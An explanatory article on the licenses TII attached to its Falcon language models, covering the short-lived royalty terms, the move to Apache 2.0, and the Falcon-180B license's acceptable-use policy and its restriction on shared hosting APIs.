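# Terms and Origins of the Falcon-180B TII License

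## How did TII license its Falcon models before Falcon-180B?

The Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0, or Falcon-180B license, governs the use of a large language model that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023. Most uses are free, but a company that wants to sell shared access to the model over the internet needs a separate license from TII. The Falcon-180B license was the third set of terms TII had attached to a Falcon model since May 2023. TII first charged commercial users royalties, then dropped them within a week and adopted Apache 2.0, a standard open source license that requires no payment.

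TII is a research center within the Advanced Technology Research Council, an Abu Dhabi government body, according to the Reuters article *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023). TII first presented Falcon in March 2023. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters, or weights, which are the values that training adjusts and the model uses to predict the next piece of a text. TII trained Falcon-7B on 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), Falcon-40B on 1 trillion and Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, TII's paper on the family (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023).

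### What a license for model weights does

TII published the weight files for Falcon on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. This made Falcon an open-weights model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters. What people may do with them after that depends mostly on the license. Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute it, and a license is the owner's permission for others to do some or all of this, usually on conditions. One such condition is a royalty, a payment for use that is often a share of the user's revenue.

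Inference is running a finished model to get answers from it. Fine-tuning is training the model further, on a much smaller set of examples, so that it does better at a particular job. This produces new weights, which TII's licenses treat as a Derivative Work, a work based on the original. Customers can run or fine-tune a model without holding its weights, because a company can keep the model on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests and receive results. Anyone drafting a license for weights therefore has to consider both people who pass on copies and people who keep their copy and sell its output.

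### Apache 2.0

The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that publishes free software, released Apache 2.0 in January 2004 as a license designed for ordinary programs. Its standard text, reproduced in the *Apache License 2.0* entry of SPDX's catalog of software licenses, grants a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright license to copy, change and sublicense the work and to distribute the result.

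People who distribute Apache-licensed work must include a copy of the license, mark the files they have changed, and keep the copyright, patent and attribution notices, including those in any NOTICE file that came with the work. A bank that runs an Apache-licensed model on its own computers and never gives out a copy has none of these duties. It also doesn't have to share its improvements. The Apache Software Foundation's *Frequent Questions about Apache Licensing* says that people may sell their modified code, give it away or keep it secret.

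A copyleft license, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires modified versions to stay under the same terms. Apache 2.0 has no such requirement. In *Licence Profile*, a 2010 legal commentary, Sinclair points to the end of the license's redistribution section, which lets people put their modifications, and Derivative Works as a whole, under different terms.

Apache 2.0 also covers patents, which most permissive licenses leave out. Without a patent grant, an owner could let people copy a program and then sue them for using a patented method it contains. Each contributor licenses those of its patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the work to which it was submitted. Sinclair considers this relatively narrow, since it seems to leave out patents that only a later modification would infringe. A licensee who sues anyone claiming that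 the work infringes a patent loses its own patent licenses for that work on the day it files. The clause ends only the patent licenses, and the copyright grant has no matching provision, although Sinclair writes that the whole license ceases.

### The May 2023 license

TII (2023) adapted its first license, the TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0, from Apache 2.0, and warned in an opening note that it was "different to other 'open source' licenses" readers might know. The license covered six models: Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B, an instruction-following version of each, Falcon-RW-1B, and Falcon-RW-7B. TII kept Apache's perpetual and irrevocable copyright grant and most of its rules on notices, but added terms about money and sharing.

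Anyone who wanted to make Commercial Use of a Falcon model had to apply to TII in writing. Commercial Use meant use with revenue directly attributable to it or, for a new use case, a reasonable expectation of such revenue. TII bound itself to no criteria for its decision and no deadline. An applicant whom TII accepted became a Commercial User and had to report, once a year, all revenue attributable to the model. TII would set the royalty rate in its written permission, and if it named no rate, 10% applied. The royalty was due within 30 days of the anniversary of the permission, on revenue above $1 million:

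royalty = 10% × (attributable revenue in the year − $1 million)

A company with $3 million of attributable revenue would pay 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. The royalty applies to "Attributable Revenue that exceeds the Royalty Threshold", which most naturally means only the revenue above $1 million, though one could try to read it as the full $3 million. A company with $900,000 would pay nothing, but it still needed TII's permission and had to report.

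The license required every commercial user to apply to TII, but TII's own summary made this unclear. The summary appeared on the model card of Falcon-7B (the page that describes a model on Hugging Face), and its wording is preserved in TII's *Update license info to Apache 2.0*, the edit that removed it. It said that companies with attributable revenue below $1 million a year were exempt from royalties, and "otherwise you should enter in a commercial agreement with TII". A startup that relied on the card could have concluded that it didn't need to contact TII at all. The license's definition of commercial use could also mislead users. Only *directly* attributable revenue made a use commercial, but once TII had given permission, the royalty applied to revenue attributable "directly or indirectly", a broader and much less certain amount.

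People who were not Commercial Users owed no royalty, but they had to release any modification or Derivative Work under the same license, unaltered, and supply its source. For a fine-tuned model, TII defined source to include the training data. It also counted making a model available to third parties "via any means" as distribution. On a plain reading, a university group that fine-tuned Falcon-40B on its own interview transcripts and put the result online as a chatbot would have had to publish both the new weights and the transcripts. TII itself had no such duty, since it offered Falcon only as finished weights. Commercial Users could choose their own terms for their modifications, so a company with TII's permission and less than $1 million in revenue did not have to pay the royalty or share its modifications.

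Two other additions applied to everyone. Public statements about a Derivative Work had to credit Falcon and TII using set wording, and the definition of Derivative Works included models that others trained on Falcon's outputs.

The Abu Dhabi Media Office announced Falcon-40B as "open source for research and commercial use" and did not mention royalties. The press repeated the label. Warner (2023), in *Abu Dhabi's TII makes large language model Falcon open source*, wrote of a decision to give the technology away freely. Yet a company could not lawfully build a paid product on Falcon-40B without first asking TII, which is hard to reconcile with any usual sense of "open source". The license's origin in the Apache License does not support the label either, because the Apache Software Foundation lets others modify its license but insists that the result is "NOT the Apache License, just a new license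 inspired by ours".

A thread on the forum of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, reproduces the May 2023 license and accuses TII in its title of "pretending to have 'Open Source'". The charge is a fair criticism of how TII launched Falcon-40B, but by the thread's last activity in January 2025, it had been out of date for more than a year and a half.

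### The move to Apache 2.0

The royalty terms lasted less than a week. TII's parent council announced Falcon-40B on May 25, 2023. TII's *falcon-40b Commit History* (2023), the log of changes to the model's page, shows that TII's developers added the license file and prepared the model's card for public release on May 26. On May 30 the page gained a tag that identified the license as TII's own. On May 31 a Hugging Face employee changed the tag to Apache 2.0, and TII's account then rewrote the license information on the card and deleted the old license.

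TII explained the waiver the same day in a press release, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023). It said it was waiving royalties "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI". Ebtesam Almazrouei, who directed TII's AI Cross-Center Unit, added that the waiver "promotes inclusive tech advancements for a cohesive society". TII expected users to start projects faster and to have less trouble managing licenses. It also told them that they would have access to "any patent covered by the software in question", which is looser and more generous than the patent clause of Apache 2.0. It is reasonable to guess that complaints from developers changed TII's mind, but TII did not say whether they had, or why it had wanted royalties six days earlier.

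The press release covered only Falcon-40B, but TII also changed Falcon-7B's license. TII's *falcon-7b Commit History* (2023) lists a license file from May 25 and the same series of edits on May 31: a new license tag, a revised model card, and the removal of the old license. The revised card offered the model under Apache 2.0 "without any royalties or restrictions", a slight exaggeration because the license places obligations on people who redistribute the model. TII also changed the license of the instruction-following version of Falcon-40B, according to its *Commit History* for that model.

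Some later accounts get this episode wrong. *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, correctly reports the 10 percent fee but says TII "quickly reverted" to a more permissive license, although the logs contain no earlier permissive license. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023), an opinion piece from a European think tank, makes a larger error. It says TII first released Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, which the change log and TII's own press release both contradict. The error matters little to somebody who downloaded the model in June 2023 or later, but it makes the Falcon-180B license look like TII's first departure from open source terms, when TII had started with restrictive terms and then dropped them.

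Middle East AI News' *TII announces Falcon 180B LLM*, last updated on September 7, 2023, makes the more serious claim that TII, having released Falcon-40B under Apache 2.0, "has now withdrawn the licence". It names no source, and the evidence is against it. TII's log for Falcon-40B has only one entry between mid-July and late September 2023, a September 5 clean-up of the model card with a note that a call for proposals had ended. Perhaps somebody mistook the end of that program, which had offered computing power to promising projects, for the end of the license. In November 2023, Almazrouei and colleagues still listed Falcon-7B and Falcon-40B as available under Apache 2.0, and only Falcon-180B under a "Responsible use license". TII's *Falcon-7B* card still gives Apache 2.0, as does the copy of the Falcon-40B card in Microsoft's model catalog, Microsoft Azure's *tiiuae-falcon-40b*.

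### Falcon-40B's license and Falcon-180B

TII could not have withdrawn the license from anyone who already had the model. The copyright grant in Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, and the text contains no clause that lets the licensor end it. The European IP Helpdesk (2020), an advisory service of the European Commission, also describes the license as irrevocable once granted. TII could have taken the files down or published an improved Falcon-40B on other terms, but everyone who had downloaded the original would have kept the right to use and redistribute it under Apache 2.0. A single surviving copy on another website would therefore have been enough to keep the model available.

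Some users thought this permanence restricted how TII could license later models. In the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, one user asked whether Falcon-180B was based on Falcon-40B and thought that, if so, it would have to share the Apache license. Another participant regretted that the new model was not open source but correctly answered that there was no conflict.

TII owned Falcon-40B, so it needed no license to use the model. It could have built Falcon-180B directly from Falcon-40B and still released it on any terms it liked. This would be true even if Falcon-40B had been under the GPL, because copyleft binds only the people who receive a work. Falcon-40B was under Apache 2.0, which is not copyleft, so anyone else could also have fine-tuned it and released the result under a restrictive license, provided they kept the notices and included a copy of the Apache license.

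The premise of the question also looks wrong. TII's model card, *Falcon-180B*, calls the two smaller models its "little brothers", which suggests only a family resemblance. Figures from Almazrouei and colleagues point to separate training runs, with Falcon-40B trained on 1 trillion tokens using 384 graphics processors and Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens using as many as 4,096.

TII had never promised to release its next model under the same license. The May 2023 license applied to six named models and excluded all other sizes and versions. When the Abu Dhabi Media Office announced Falcon-40B that month, it said TII was on track to release Falcon 180B soon but did not indicate the license terms. Developers who had built on Falcon-40B kept their rights under Apache 2.0. To use Falcon-180B, they had to accept a new license that listed forbidden uses and required TII's permission for Hosting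 Use, the sale of shared access through an API.

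## What does the Falcon-180B license allow, and what does it require?

When TII released Falcon-180B on September 6, 2023, it announced the model as "open access" for research and commercial purposes and said it had based the license on Apache 2.0 (TII, 2023). TII called Falcon-40B "open source" in the same announcement, so it probably chose the weaker label for the new model on purpose. TII also replaced "open source" with "open access" in the license's opening note, but otherwise kept its warning from May. The model card on Hugging Face is worded less carefully, describing "a permissive license allowing for commercial use".

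Anyone can view the list of Falcon-180B files on Hugging Face, but only users who log in and accept TII's terms can open them. Hugging Face displays this condition: "You agree to the Falcon-180B TII license and acceptable use policy." A user who accepts gives TII evidence of a contract, which TII could rely on in addition to its copyright. The model card also lists out-of-scope uses, such as production use without adequate risk assessment. That list is probably only advice, because the user agrees to the license and the policy but not to the card. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) makes the general point that model cards are not enforceable contracts.

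TII's *Falcon 180B TII License Version 1.0* (2023) has twelve sections. Nine follow Apache 2.0, often word for word, and TII added the other three, on acceptable use, publicity and hosting. Almazrouei and colleagues called it a "responsible use" license, a label that omits its limit on selling shared access through an API. Open Future pointed out that TII does not explain in its documentation why it added these limits.

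### The copyright and patent grants

Section 2 gives every user a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, irrevocable" copyright license to copy the model, make Derivative Works, sublicense them and distribute the results. Commercial users no longer have to apply to TII or report their revenue, as they did under the May 2023 license. TII's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that companies may build and sell applications on Falcon-180B, or use it in internal tools, on machines they own or lease.

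The equivalent sentence in Apache 2.0, as SPDX reproduces it, also contains the words "no-charge, royalty-free". TII removed them from the grant and added Section 2.2, which makes the license free of charge "other than where you are a Hosting User". It did the same with the patent license in Section 3.2. The change lets TII charge Hosting Users, the companies it permits to sell shared access. Everyone else pays nothing, as under Apache 2.0. A Hosting User that also runs the model for its own staff can argue that this second use is free, because Section 9.4 treats a company as a Hosting User only "for that purpose".

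TII copied the rest of the patent clause from Apache 2.0, including the rule on lawsuits. Suppose a company that uses Falcon-180B owns a patent on a method for running language models faster. If it sues a rival for using Falcon-180B, claiming that the model infringes this patent, it loses its own patent license for the model. A counterclaim has the same effect, and a suit by a sister company could too, since the license defines "You" to include all entities under common control. Suing the rival over an unrelated product would not affect the company's patent license.

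The company would keep its copyright license, so it could continue running the model without legal risk unless TII or another contributor held a patent that the model infringed.

### Publishing a fine-tuned model

TII dropped its May requirement that users release their Derivative Works and the training data behind them. The definition of Derivative Works also no longer mentions models that others train on Falcon's outputs.

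Publishing the weights does bring duties. Take a small firm in Madrid that fine-tunes Falcon-180B on Spanish tax rulings and posts the result online as "Tributo-180B". Under Sections 4 and 6, it must do the following:

1. Give every recipient a copy of the Falcon-180B license.
2. Put prominent notices on the files it has modified, stating that it changed them. People can't read weight files as text, so a note beside them will probably have to do.
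3. Keep TII's copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in any Source form that it distributes.
4. Reproduce the attribution notices from TII's NOTICE file, if the download contains one.
5. Make the Acceptable Use Policy an enforceable part of any license or contract that covers Tributo-180B.
6. Do the same with the restrictions on hosting, which the license cites here by the wrong section number.
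7. State prominently, whenever it speaks publicly about the model, that Tributo-180B "is built using Falcon LLM technology from the Technology Innovation Institute".

The duty to keep notices in the Source form has little effect on a firm that publishes only weights, because TII classifies a trained or fine-tuned model as Object form. The main difference from Apache 2.0 is the duties to bind recipients. Apache 2.0 lets a distributor pass on a model without restricting what the next person does with it.

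Section 4.2 lets the firm add its own copyright statement and set "additional or different" terms for its modifications or for Tributo-180B as a whole. The firm could charge for the weights or forbid commercial use, but it could not offer the whole model under plain Apache 2.0, because recipients would then have no duty to follow TII's policy. The simplest course is to reuse the Falcon-180B license, which includes a short copyright notice for developers to fill in, in an appendix. In *Update LICENSE*, the Hugging Face user papahawk filled it in as "Copyright 2024 Papa Hawk". A developer can use such a notice to claim copyright only in what it added, because using TII's license does not transfer TII's copyright.

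Another user, TeeZee, published a compressed version of the chat model and in February 2024 uploaded a copy of TII's license with it. TeeZee added the Acceptable Use Policy as a separate file. However, Hugging Face displays this version's license as "unknown", so someone who looked only at the label would not learn about the restrictions.

In March 2026, the Falcon-180B license on TII's website lacked Section 4.2. The copy that papahawk uploaded contains it, and so does the *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024), TII's license for a later model, which is on the same page of the site. The omission looks like a copying mistake. It probably makes little difference in practice, because Section 2 allows sublicensing and Section 4.1 assumes that distributors will write their own licenses.

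The duty to credit TII applies to "any public statement regarding a Derivative Work", and Section 6 does not limit it to distributed models. A bank that fine-tuned Falcon-180B for internal use and mentioned the result in a press release would have to include the sentence, but not if it had used the original model unchanged. TII's wording is awkward for a short social media post, but users may ask for a reasonably adjusted version, which TII promises not to unreasonably refuse or delay. Section 8 otherwise does not permit the use of TII's trademarks, except to describe a model's origin in the customary way. The Madrid firm may say that it started from Falcon-180B, but calling its own product "Falcon Tax" would be risky.

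TII provides the model "as is" and excludes liability for damages as far as the law allows. The firm may sell its customers a warranty on Tributo-180B, but it must then cover any loss that the warranty causes TII.

### The Acceptable Use Policy

TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) consists of four prohibitions. Users may not use Falcon-180B or a Derivative Work:

- in any way that violates an applicable law or regulation, from local to international
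- to exploit or harm minors or living beings in any way, or to attempt to
- to generate or spread verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others
- to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers and calls TII's policy "fairly minimal". Stability AI, which also releases model weights, has more than 45 itemized prohibitions. In the longer paper of the same title, Klyman (2024) counts 127 different restrictions across the 30 policies, 69 of them in Anthropic's. Some developers ban misinformation outright, but TII bans it only if it is verifiably false and the user intends to cause harm. A student who asks Falcon-180B for a fake news story to use in a class on propaganda does not break this rule.

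The list of prohibited uses is short but broad. Read literally, the ban on harming "living beings in any way" would stop a pest-control company from asking the model for advice on rat poison. The ban on disparaging others might apply to a harsh restaurant review, though the words "or otherwise harass" suggest that TII had abuse in mind. The ban on illegal use is broader still, because anyone who breaks any law using the model also breaches the license.

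Section 5.1 makes users responsible for everyone who uses the model on their behalf, such as employees and contractors. Under Section 5.2, nobody may use text from Falcon-180B, "directly or indirectly", to create other works for a purpose that conflicts with the policy. A campaign worker who asked the model for a neutral biography of an opponent and then worked it into a defamatory leaflet would break this rule. The license allows people to train another model on Falcon's outputs if that model's purpose is acceptable under the policy. However, a stranger who finds a Falcon-written text on a website has not agreed to the license, so TII would have trouble enforcing Section 5.2 against them.

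TII would also have trouble noticing violations. A company that serves a model from its own computers can limit or ban an account, as Klyman describes, but TII has no such control over a copy on someone else's computer. Klyman adds that nobody has tested the legality of enforcing similar restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, which combine open access with rules on use. Falcon-180B's rules may still deter violations, because most companies would rather follow a clear policy than break it.

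### TII's power to change the policy

Soon after the release, users noticed that they had to comply with future versions of the policy as well as the one they had accepted. In the Hugging Face discussion *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, wrh00 asked whether TII could change the policy whenever it liked and "effectively nullify your previous license", and suspected that TII might bring back royalties once people depended on the model. A participant in *Falcon 40B license vs 180B* argued that if a business succeeded with Falcon and TII wanted its money, TII could put it out of business by adding one line to the policy. This participant considered the new terms worse than the royalty-bearing license of May.

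Users have good reason to be concerned that TII can change the acceptable use policy after they accept the license. The license defines the policy as "the latest version from time to time" on TII's website, and Section 5.3 tells users to monitor the page. TII does not have to notify anyone, give reasons or allow time to adjust, and users have no right to stay on the version they accepted. The word "irrevocable" gives them limited protection, because the copyright grant is "subject to the terms and conditions of this License", which include compliance with the current policy.

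Still, a new rule would not cancel the whole license. If TII banned medical advice, a hospital would have to stop using Falcon-180B for diagnosis but could go on using it to draft letters. TII also probably could not use the policy to introduce royalties, because Section 2.2 makes use free for everyone except Hosting Users. A demand for payment is hardly a rule about acceptable use, and no term in the license expressly lets the policy override Section 2.2.

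It is easier to imagine TII reaching the same result indirectly, by forbidding the use of Falcon-180B in some industry and then selling exceptions. The license doesn't limit the subjects that the policy may cover, and Klyman found that other developers already use such policies to keep out competitors or whole industries. Courts in many countries restrict one-sided powers to change a contract, for example by requiring good faith, so TII might lose if it tried this, but a small company could go bankrupt before the case was decided.

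TII has not used the power so far. As of July 2026, its website still showed the same four prohibitions under the date September 2023. The policy file in TII's *falcon-180b-license* repository, which dates from the time of the release, is 613 bytes long. TeeZee's copy of the policy is also 613 bytes long and contains the same four prohibitions, so the wording has very likely never changed. TII repeated the four prohibitions in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 2 11B.

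TII has not changed the policy in nearly three years, which is some reassurance about its intentions, but it has had little to gain from a change. Hugging Face's page for Falcon-180B shows only 60 downloads in a month, and TII could collect little money from so few users. Anyone who builds a lasting business on Falcon-180B still faces the legal risk, which users of Falcon-40B do not face under Apache 2.0.

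TII's power to change the policy also creates a problem for people who redistribute the model. If the Madrid firm copied the 2023 policy into its own license and TII later added a prohibition, the firm's customers would be following an outdated list. The firm could avoid this by referring to the current policy on TII's website, but its customers would then have to accept rules from an organization they had never dealt with.

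### No termination or governing-law clause

The license has no general termination clause and does not specify which country's law governs it. Apache 2.0 also lacks both, but the omission matters more in TII's license because TII regulates what people do with the model, while Apache 2.0 requires little beyond notices.

The only event that expressly ends any permission under the license is a patent lawsuit, and the license has no notice period or procedure for correcting a breach. If a company used Falcon-180B to harass a journalist, TII could argue that the company had lost its license for good. The company could reply that only the harassment was unlicensed and that its other uses remain lawful. It could also argue that the harassment only broke a promise, for which TII can claim damages under contract law but not sue for copyright infringement.

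The license's wording makes some duties stronger than others. Section 4 allows distribution "provided that You meet the following conditions", so a developer who leaves out the license or the use restrictions probably has no permission to distribute. Sections 5 and 6 state only that users "must comply" with the policy and "shall include" the credit to TII. US courts distinguish between a license's conditions and its promises, and may treat a broken promise as only a breach of contract. On this reading, a company that forgot to credit TII in a press release would not infringe copyright. If a user misuses the model, the most natural reading is that the license does not cover the forbidden use but still permits other uses, since TII called the grant irrevocable and reserved no right to end it. TII could still argue that general contract law lets it end the agreement after a serious breach.

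The answer may depend on which country's court hears the case. TII is in Abu Dhabi, the firm is in Madrid, and its customers could be anywhere, so the court would first have to decide whose law applied. Countries differ on what counts as defamation and on how far a company may change its terms after a customer has agreed to them. They may also differ on whether copyright protects model weights at all, since a training program, not a person, sets the values. If copyright did not protect them, TII would have to rely mainly on contract. It could hold users to the terms they accepted on Hugging Face, but it would have a much weaker claim against someone who obtained the weights elsewhere and never agreed to the terms.

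## Which services need a separate license from TII?

Section 9 of the Falcon-180B license excludes Hosting Use from the broad permission in Section 2. This exclusion depends on how a company delivers the model, regardless of the company's size or revenue.

### How the clause works

Section 9.1 defines Hosting Use as any use of Falcon-180B, or of a Derivative Work, "to offer shared instances or managed services" to third-party users "in an inference or finetuning API form". A shared instance is one running copy of the model that answers requests from many customers. The license does not define "managed services", which in the cloud industry usually means software that the provider runs for the customer. A fine-tuning API lets customers upload examples and train their own version of the model on the provider's machines.

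Hosting Use requires third-party users, so a banking group, which counts as a single "You", could run one copy of Falcon-180B and let every subsidiary call it through an API. The definition has no payment condition, so as worded it covers free public APIs as well as paid ones.

Section 9.2 makes an exception for "applications and integrated end user products" that use the model in the background. Section 9.1 is expressly subject to this exception, so a service that fits the descriptions in both sections is exempt.

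Under Section 9.3, a company that wants to make Hosting Use must apply in writing to a dedicated TII email address and provide whatever information TII requires. TII did not commit to any criteria or deadline. If TII agrees, the company becomes a Hosting User under Section 9.4, and a separate license governs its hosting. That license may include a fee, as Sections 2.2 and 3.2 allow. Permission also seems to apply to a particular model, since the clause refers to Hosting Use "of that Work". A host with permission for the original Falcon-180B should check whether it extends to fine-tuned versions.

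TII worded this restriction more strongly than the duties to follow its policy and credit TII. Under Section 9.3, users "are not licensed" for Hosting Use. A company that sold shared access without permission would have no license for that use, so TII could probably sue it for copyright infringement as well as breach of contract, if copyright protects the weights.

The structure comes from the Commercial Use clause in TII's May 2023 license:

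| | May 2023 license, Section 8 | Falcon-180B license, Section 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Use that needs permission | Commercial Use | Hosting Use |
| Where to apply | A TII "sales" email address | A TII "partnerships" email address |
| Status once TII agrees | Commercial User | Hosting User |
| Price | 10% of attributable revenue above $1 million, unless TII set another rate | Left to the separate license |
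| Terms that then apply | The same license | The separate license |

The new clause affects far fewer companies, because most businesses that use a language model do not sell API access to it. But a prospective Hosting User has to ask TII for the price, whereas an applicant in May 2023 knew the default royalty in advance.

### The wrong section number

Section 4.1(b) requires anyone who distributes Falcon-180B or a Derivative Work to pass on the "hosting-based restrictions as set out in Section 8". Section 8 is about trademarks and does not mention hosting. The hosting restrictions are in Section 9.

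Comparison with the May 2023 license suggests how the mistake arose. That license covered trademarks in Section 7 and Commercial Use in Section 8. TII later inserted a new Section 5 on acceptable use, which raised every later section number by one. The drafters probably turned Commercial Use into Hosting Use while it was still Section 8, then added the new section and forgot to correct this one reference, though they gave the right number in Sections 2.2 and 3.2.

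A distributor would probably fail if it argued that it has no hosting restrictions to pass on because Section 8 contains none. Only one section of the license restricts hosting, and courts can usually disregard an obvious mistake. The distributor must also give every recipient a copy of the whole license, which includes Section 9. The text on TII's website still had the wrong section number in March 2026.

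### Internal tools, chatbots and APIs

TII's FAQ applies the clause to several common services. The FAQ refers readers to the license for full information, so it can't override Section 9. But it is still good evidence of what TII meant, and suing a company for something the FAQ allows would be awkward for TII.

An insurer that uses Falcon-180B to summarize claims for its own staff does not need a separate license, because it has no third-party users.

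A company may also charge for a chatbot built on the model, since people who type into a finished product are not using an API. A chatbot without an API falls outside Section 9.1, even though the model is arguably not "in the background" when customers talk to it directly.

Renting a dedicated instance, a running copy that serves only one customer, is also allowed. For example, a law firm could lease a server, install Falcon-180B and keep that copy to itself. According to the FAQ, the license does not stop hosting providers from leasing computing power for this purpose. It is less clear whether the provider may also install and operate the model and give the firm an API to it. That could count as a "managed service" under Section 9.1, even though only the firm uses the copy. The restriction is narrower in the FAQ, which states that the license "only restricts the provisioning of shared instances".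 A cautious provider would ask TII to confirm this in writing.

The clearest example of Hosting Use is a shared API that charges by the token. The provider runs one or more copies of the model, and many customers send prompts to them. The FAQ says that this "would require a specific license".

The same rule applies to fine-tuned versions. The Madrid firm that trained Tributo-180B on Spanish tax rulings could sell accountants a subscription to a tax assistant, but it would need TII's permission to let accounting-software companies send prompts to the model through a shared API. An unrelated host that downloaded Tributo-180B and sold access to it would also have to apply to TII. A consultant who fine-tunes the model for a client and hands over the weights is distributing a Derivative Work, which Section 4 allows without an application.

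Some services are harder to classify. Suppose a company uses Falcon-180B to sell translation through an API, so a customer's program can send a contract in Spanish and get it back in English. The model works in the background, which favors the exception, but customers reach a shared copy through an API, which counts against it. The FAQ describes the restricted activity as selling "direct access", which suggests that the test is whether customers can send the model any prompt they like. Under that test, the translation service is exempt, but a service that only forwards prompts is not. The license doesn't contain this test, so a company that relied on the test would be taking some risk.

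### Petals

Petals is a volunteer project for running language models that are too large for an ordinary computer. Each volunteer's machine runs some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next machine.

Petals added support for Falcon-180B on the day TII released it. According to the release notes for Petals *v2.2.0*, the Petals chatbot ran the chat version of the model. The developers held back the Python interface, which would have let other people's programs use and fine-tune the model, because they could not tell whether the license allowed it. They did not have this problem with Falcon-40B, which was under Apache 2.0.

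One of the developers, justheuristic, raised the question on TII's Hugging Face page in *The email from the license seems unreachable*. justheuristic explained that Petals was a noncommercial research project whose interface would let people experiment with Falcon-180B from laptops or free online notebooks, but that the interface was technically an API and "could theoretically fall under sections 9.1-9.4 of the license". Petals had emailed TII's application address for permission, but the messages bounced from every major email service it used. justheuristic asked TII whether Petals could use the model and whether somebody could check the address. By May 2026 nobody had replied in the thread, though TII may have answered privately.

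The developers were right to be concerned, because the volunteers' machines together form a copy of the model that many strangers share, and the Python interface offers both inference and fine-tuning. The definition in Section 9.1 covers "any use" of the model to offer shared access, paid or free. A volunteer would therefore be unwise to rely on the FAQ's reference to "monetizing" access, or on the argument that no single volunteer offers an instance because each holds only part of the model. Petals' temporary solution fits the license well, because a chatbot is an end-user product and a Python interface for running the model is an API.

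The emails may have bounced because of a brief technical fault. But while they were bouncing, nobody could apply in the way Section 9.3 requires, and the license does not treat silence from TII as consent.

### Amazon SageMaker JumpStart

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offered Falcon-180B under TII's license and Acceptable Use Policy through SageMaker JumpStart, a catalog of models that customers can start with a few clicks. AWS's *Falcon 180B foundation model from TII is now available* explains that JumpStart places models on "dedicated SageMaker instances" in an isolated network. The customer's programs send prompts to the customer's copy of the model, and the customer pays for the machine until deleting the deployment.

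This arrangement needs no separate license under the FAQ, because customers do not share a copy. Section 9.1 is less clear, since AWS supplies much of the service around the model and customers use it through an API. AWS may also have had a private agreement with TII that settled the matter.

A dedicated instance of Falcon-180B is expensive to run. AWS gives the model's size as 335 gigabytes, and at full precision JumpStart supported it on only one type of machine, available in two US regions. Customers could use a machine with less memory if they compressed the model, but it then took about five times as long to produce each token. A company with a few hundred questions a day would have to pay for one of these machines while it sat mostly idle. With a shared API, the company could split the cost with other customers. The hosting clause therefore makes small users less likely to find a cheap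 way to use the model, even though they never have to apply for anything themselves.

### Does the clause protect Amazon?

In its October 2023 opinion piece, Open Future argued that TII had written the clause to control cloud providers, which would need a separate license to offer the model as a service. TII had trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's cloud, where the model was now available. Open Future wrote that AWS "does not seem to be bound" by the restriction, so the clause could be seen as protecting TII's relationship with Amazon and strengthening Amazon's position. It acknowledged that there was no public information about the partnership.

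The clause does restrain cloud providers, but the FAQ offers a simpler explanation for JumpStart. Any provider may lease machines for dedicated instances, so Amazon did not need an exemption to do what AWS described. Like any other provider, Amazon would need TII's permission to sell a shared API. Evidence that TII had given Amazon this permission and refused it to competitors would change the picture, but Open Future gives no such example.

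A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. The clause favors companies that rent out whole machines over companies that sell access by the token. A startup whose only product is a shared API can't offer Falcon-180B without TII's consent. Amazon has many machines to rent, so it could benefit from the clause even if TII never intended that.

Open Future also thought the clause would probably not affect researchers and amateurs, who could run the model on their own machines. This is true of a university with a large computing cluster, but not of people who can't afford such machines, the people Petals was meant to serve.

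### Possible reasons for the restriction

TII does not seem to have explained the clause publicly. In the Hugging Face discussion about Apache 2.0, wrh00 asked why the license had been modified, and no answer from TII appears there. The FAQ describes what companies may do without giving reasons, and the license's opening note says only that hosted services "may require a separate license".

One plausible guess is that TII, which had paid to train the model, didn't want cloud companies to sell access to it without sharing the income. Another guess is that TII also wanted to choose its partners, which would fit the name of its application address.

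Hugging Face did explain a similar restriction. In July 2023 it put a custom license on text-generation-inference, its software for running language models on servers. Willison (2024) quotes the company's Julien Chaumond, who said it had wanted to protect its commercial products from "companies with bigger means than we do", which could otherwise "host an exact copy of our cloud services". Hugging Face dropped the license in April 2024. Chaumond said the license had not brought in new business by itself and had complicated contributions from outside developers, because any departure from standard licenses creates legal uncertainty.

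The comparison is limited because Hugging Face depended on outsiders to improve its code and was protecting a hosting business it already ran, whereas TII had already finished training Falcon-180B and had less to lose if developers stayed away. But the legal uncertainty that Chaumond described stopped Petals from offering its Python interface, and TII lost some of the researchers it had hoped to reach as a result.

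### TII's later licenses

TII left the hosting clause out of its next three model licenses. It published one for Falcon 2 11B in May 2024, one for Falcon Mamba 7B in August and a general license in December. In all three, TII makes the copyright and patent licenses free for every user, with no exception for Hosting Users. A company can therefore sell a shared, pay-per-token API for Falcon 2 11B without applying to TII, but it must still follow the Acceptable Use Policy and credit TII.

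The size of the models may help explain the change. The AWS post lists a much smaller default machine for the original Falcon-7B than for Falcon-180B. Permission to host a model is worth less when customers can cheaply run it themselves, so TII would have had less to gain from selling that permission. TII may equally have decided that the restriction was discouraging users.

The December 2024 license covers any "Relevant Model", which is any model that TII places under it through a copyright notice. TII can therefore use it for new releases without drafting another license. It was still the newest model license on TII's website in March 2026, so no later license posted there had restored the hosting clause. Developers who want to host a model from 2025 or 2026 should still check its copyright notice to confirm that this license applies.

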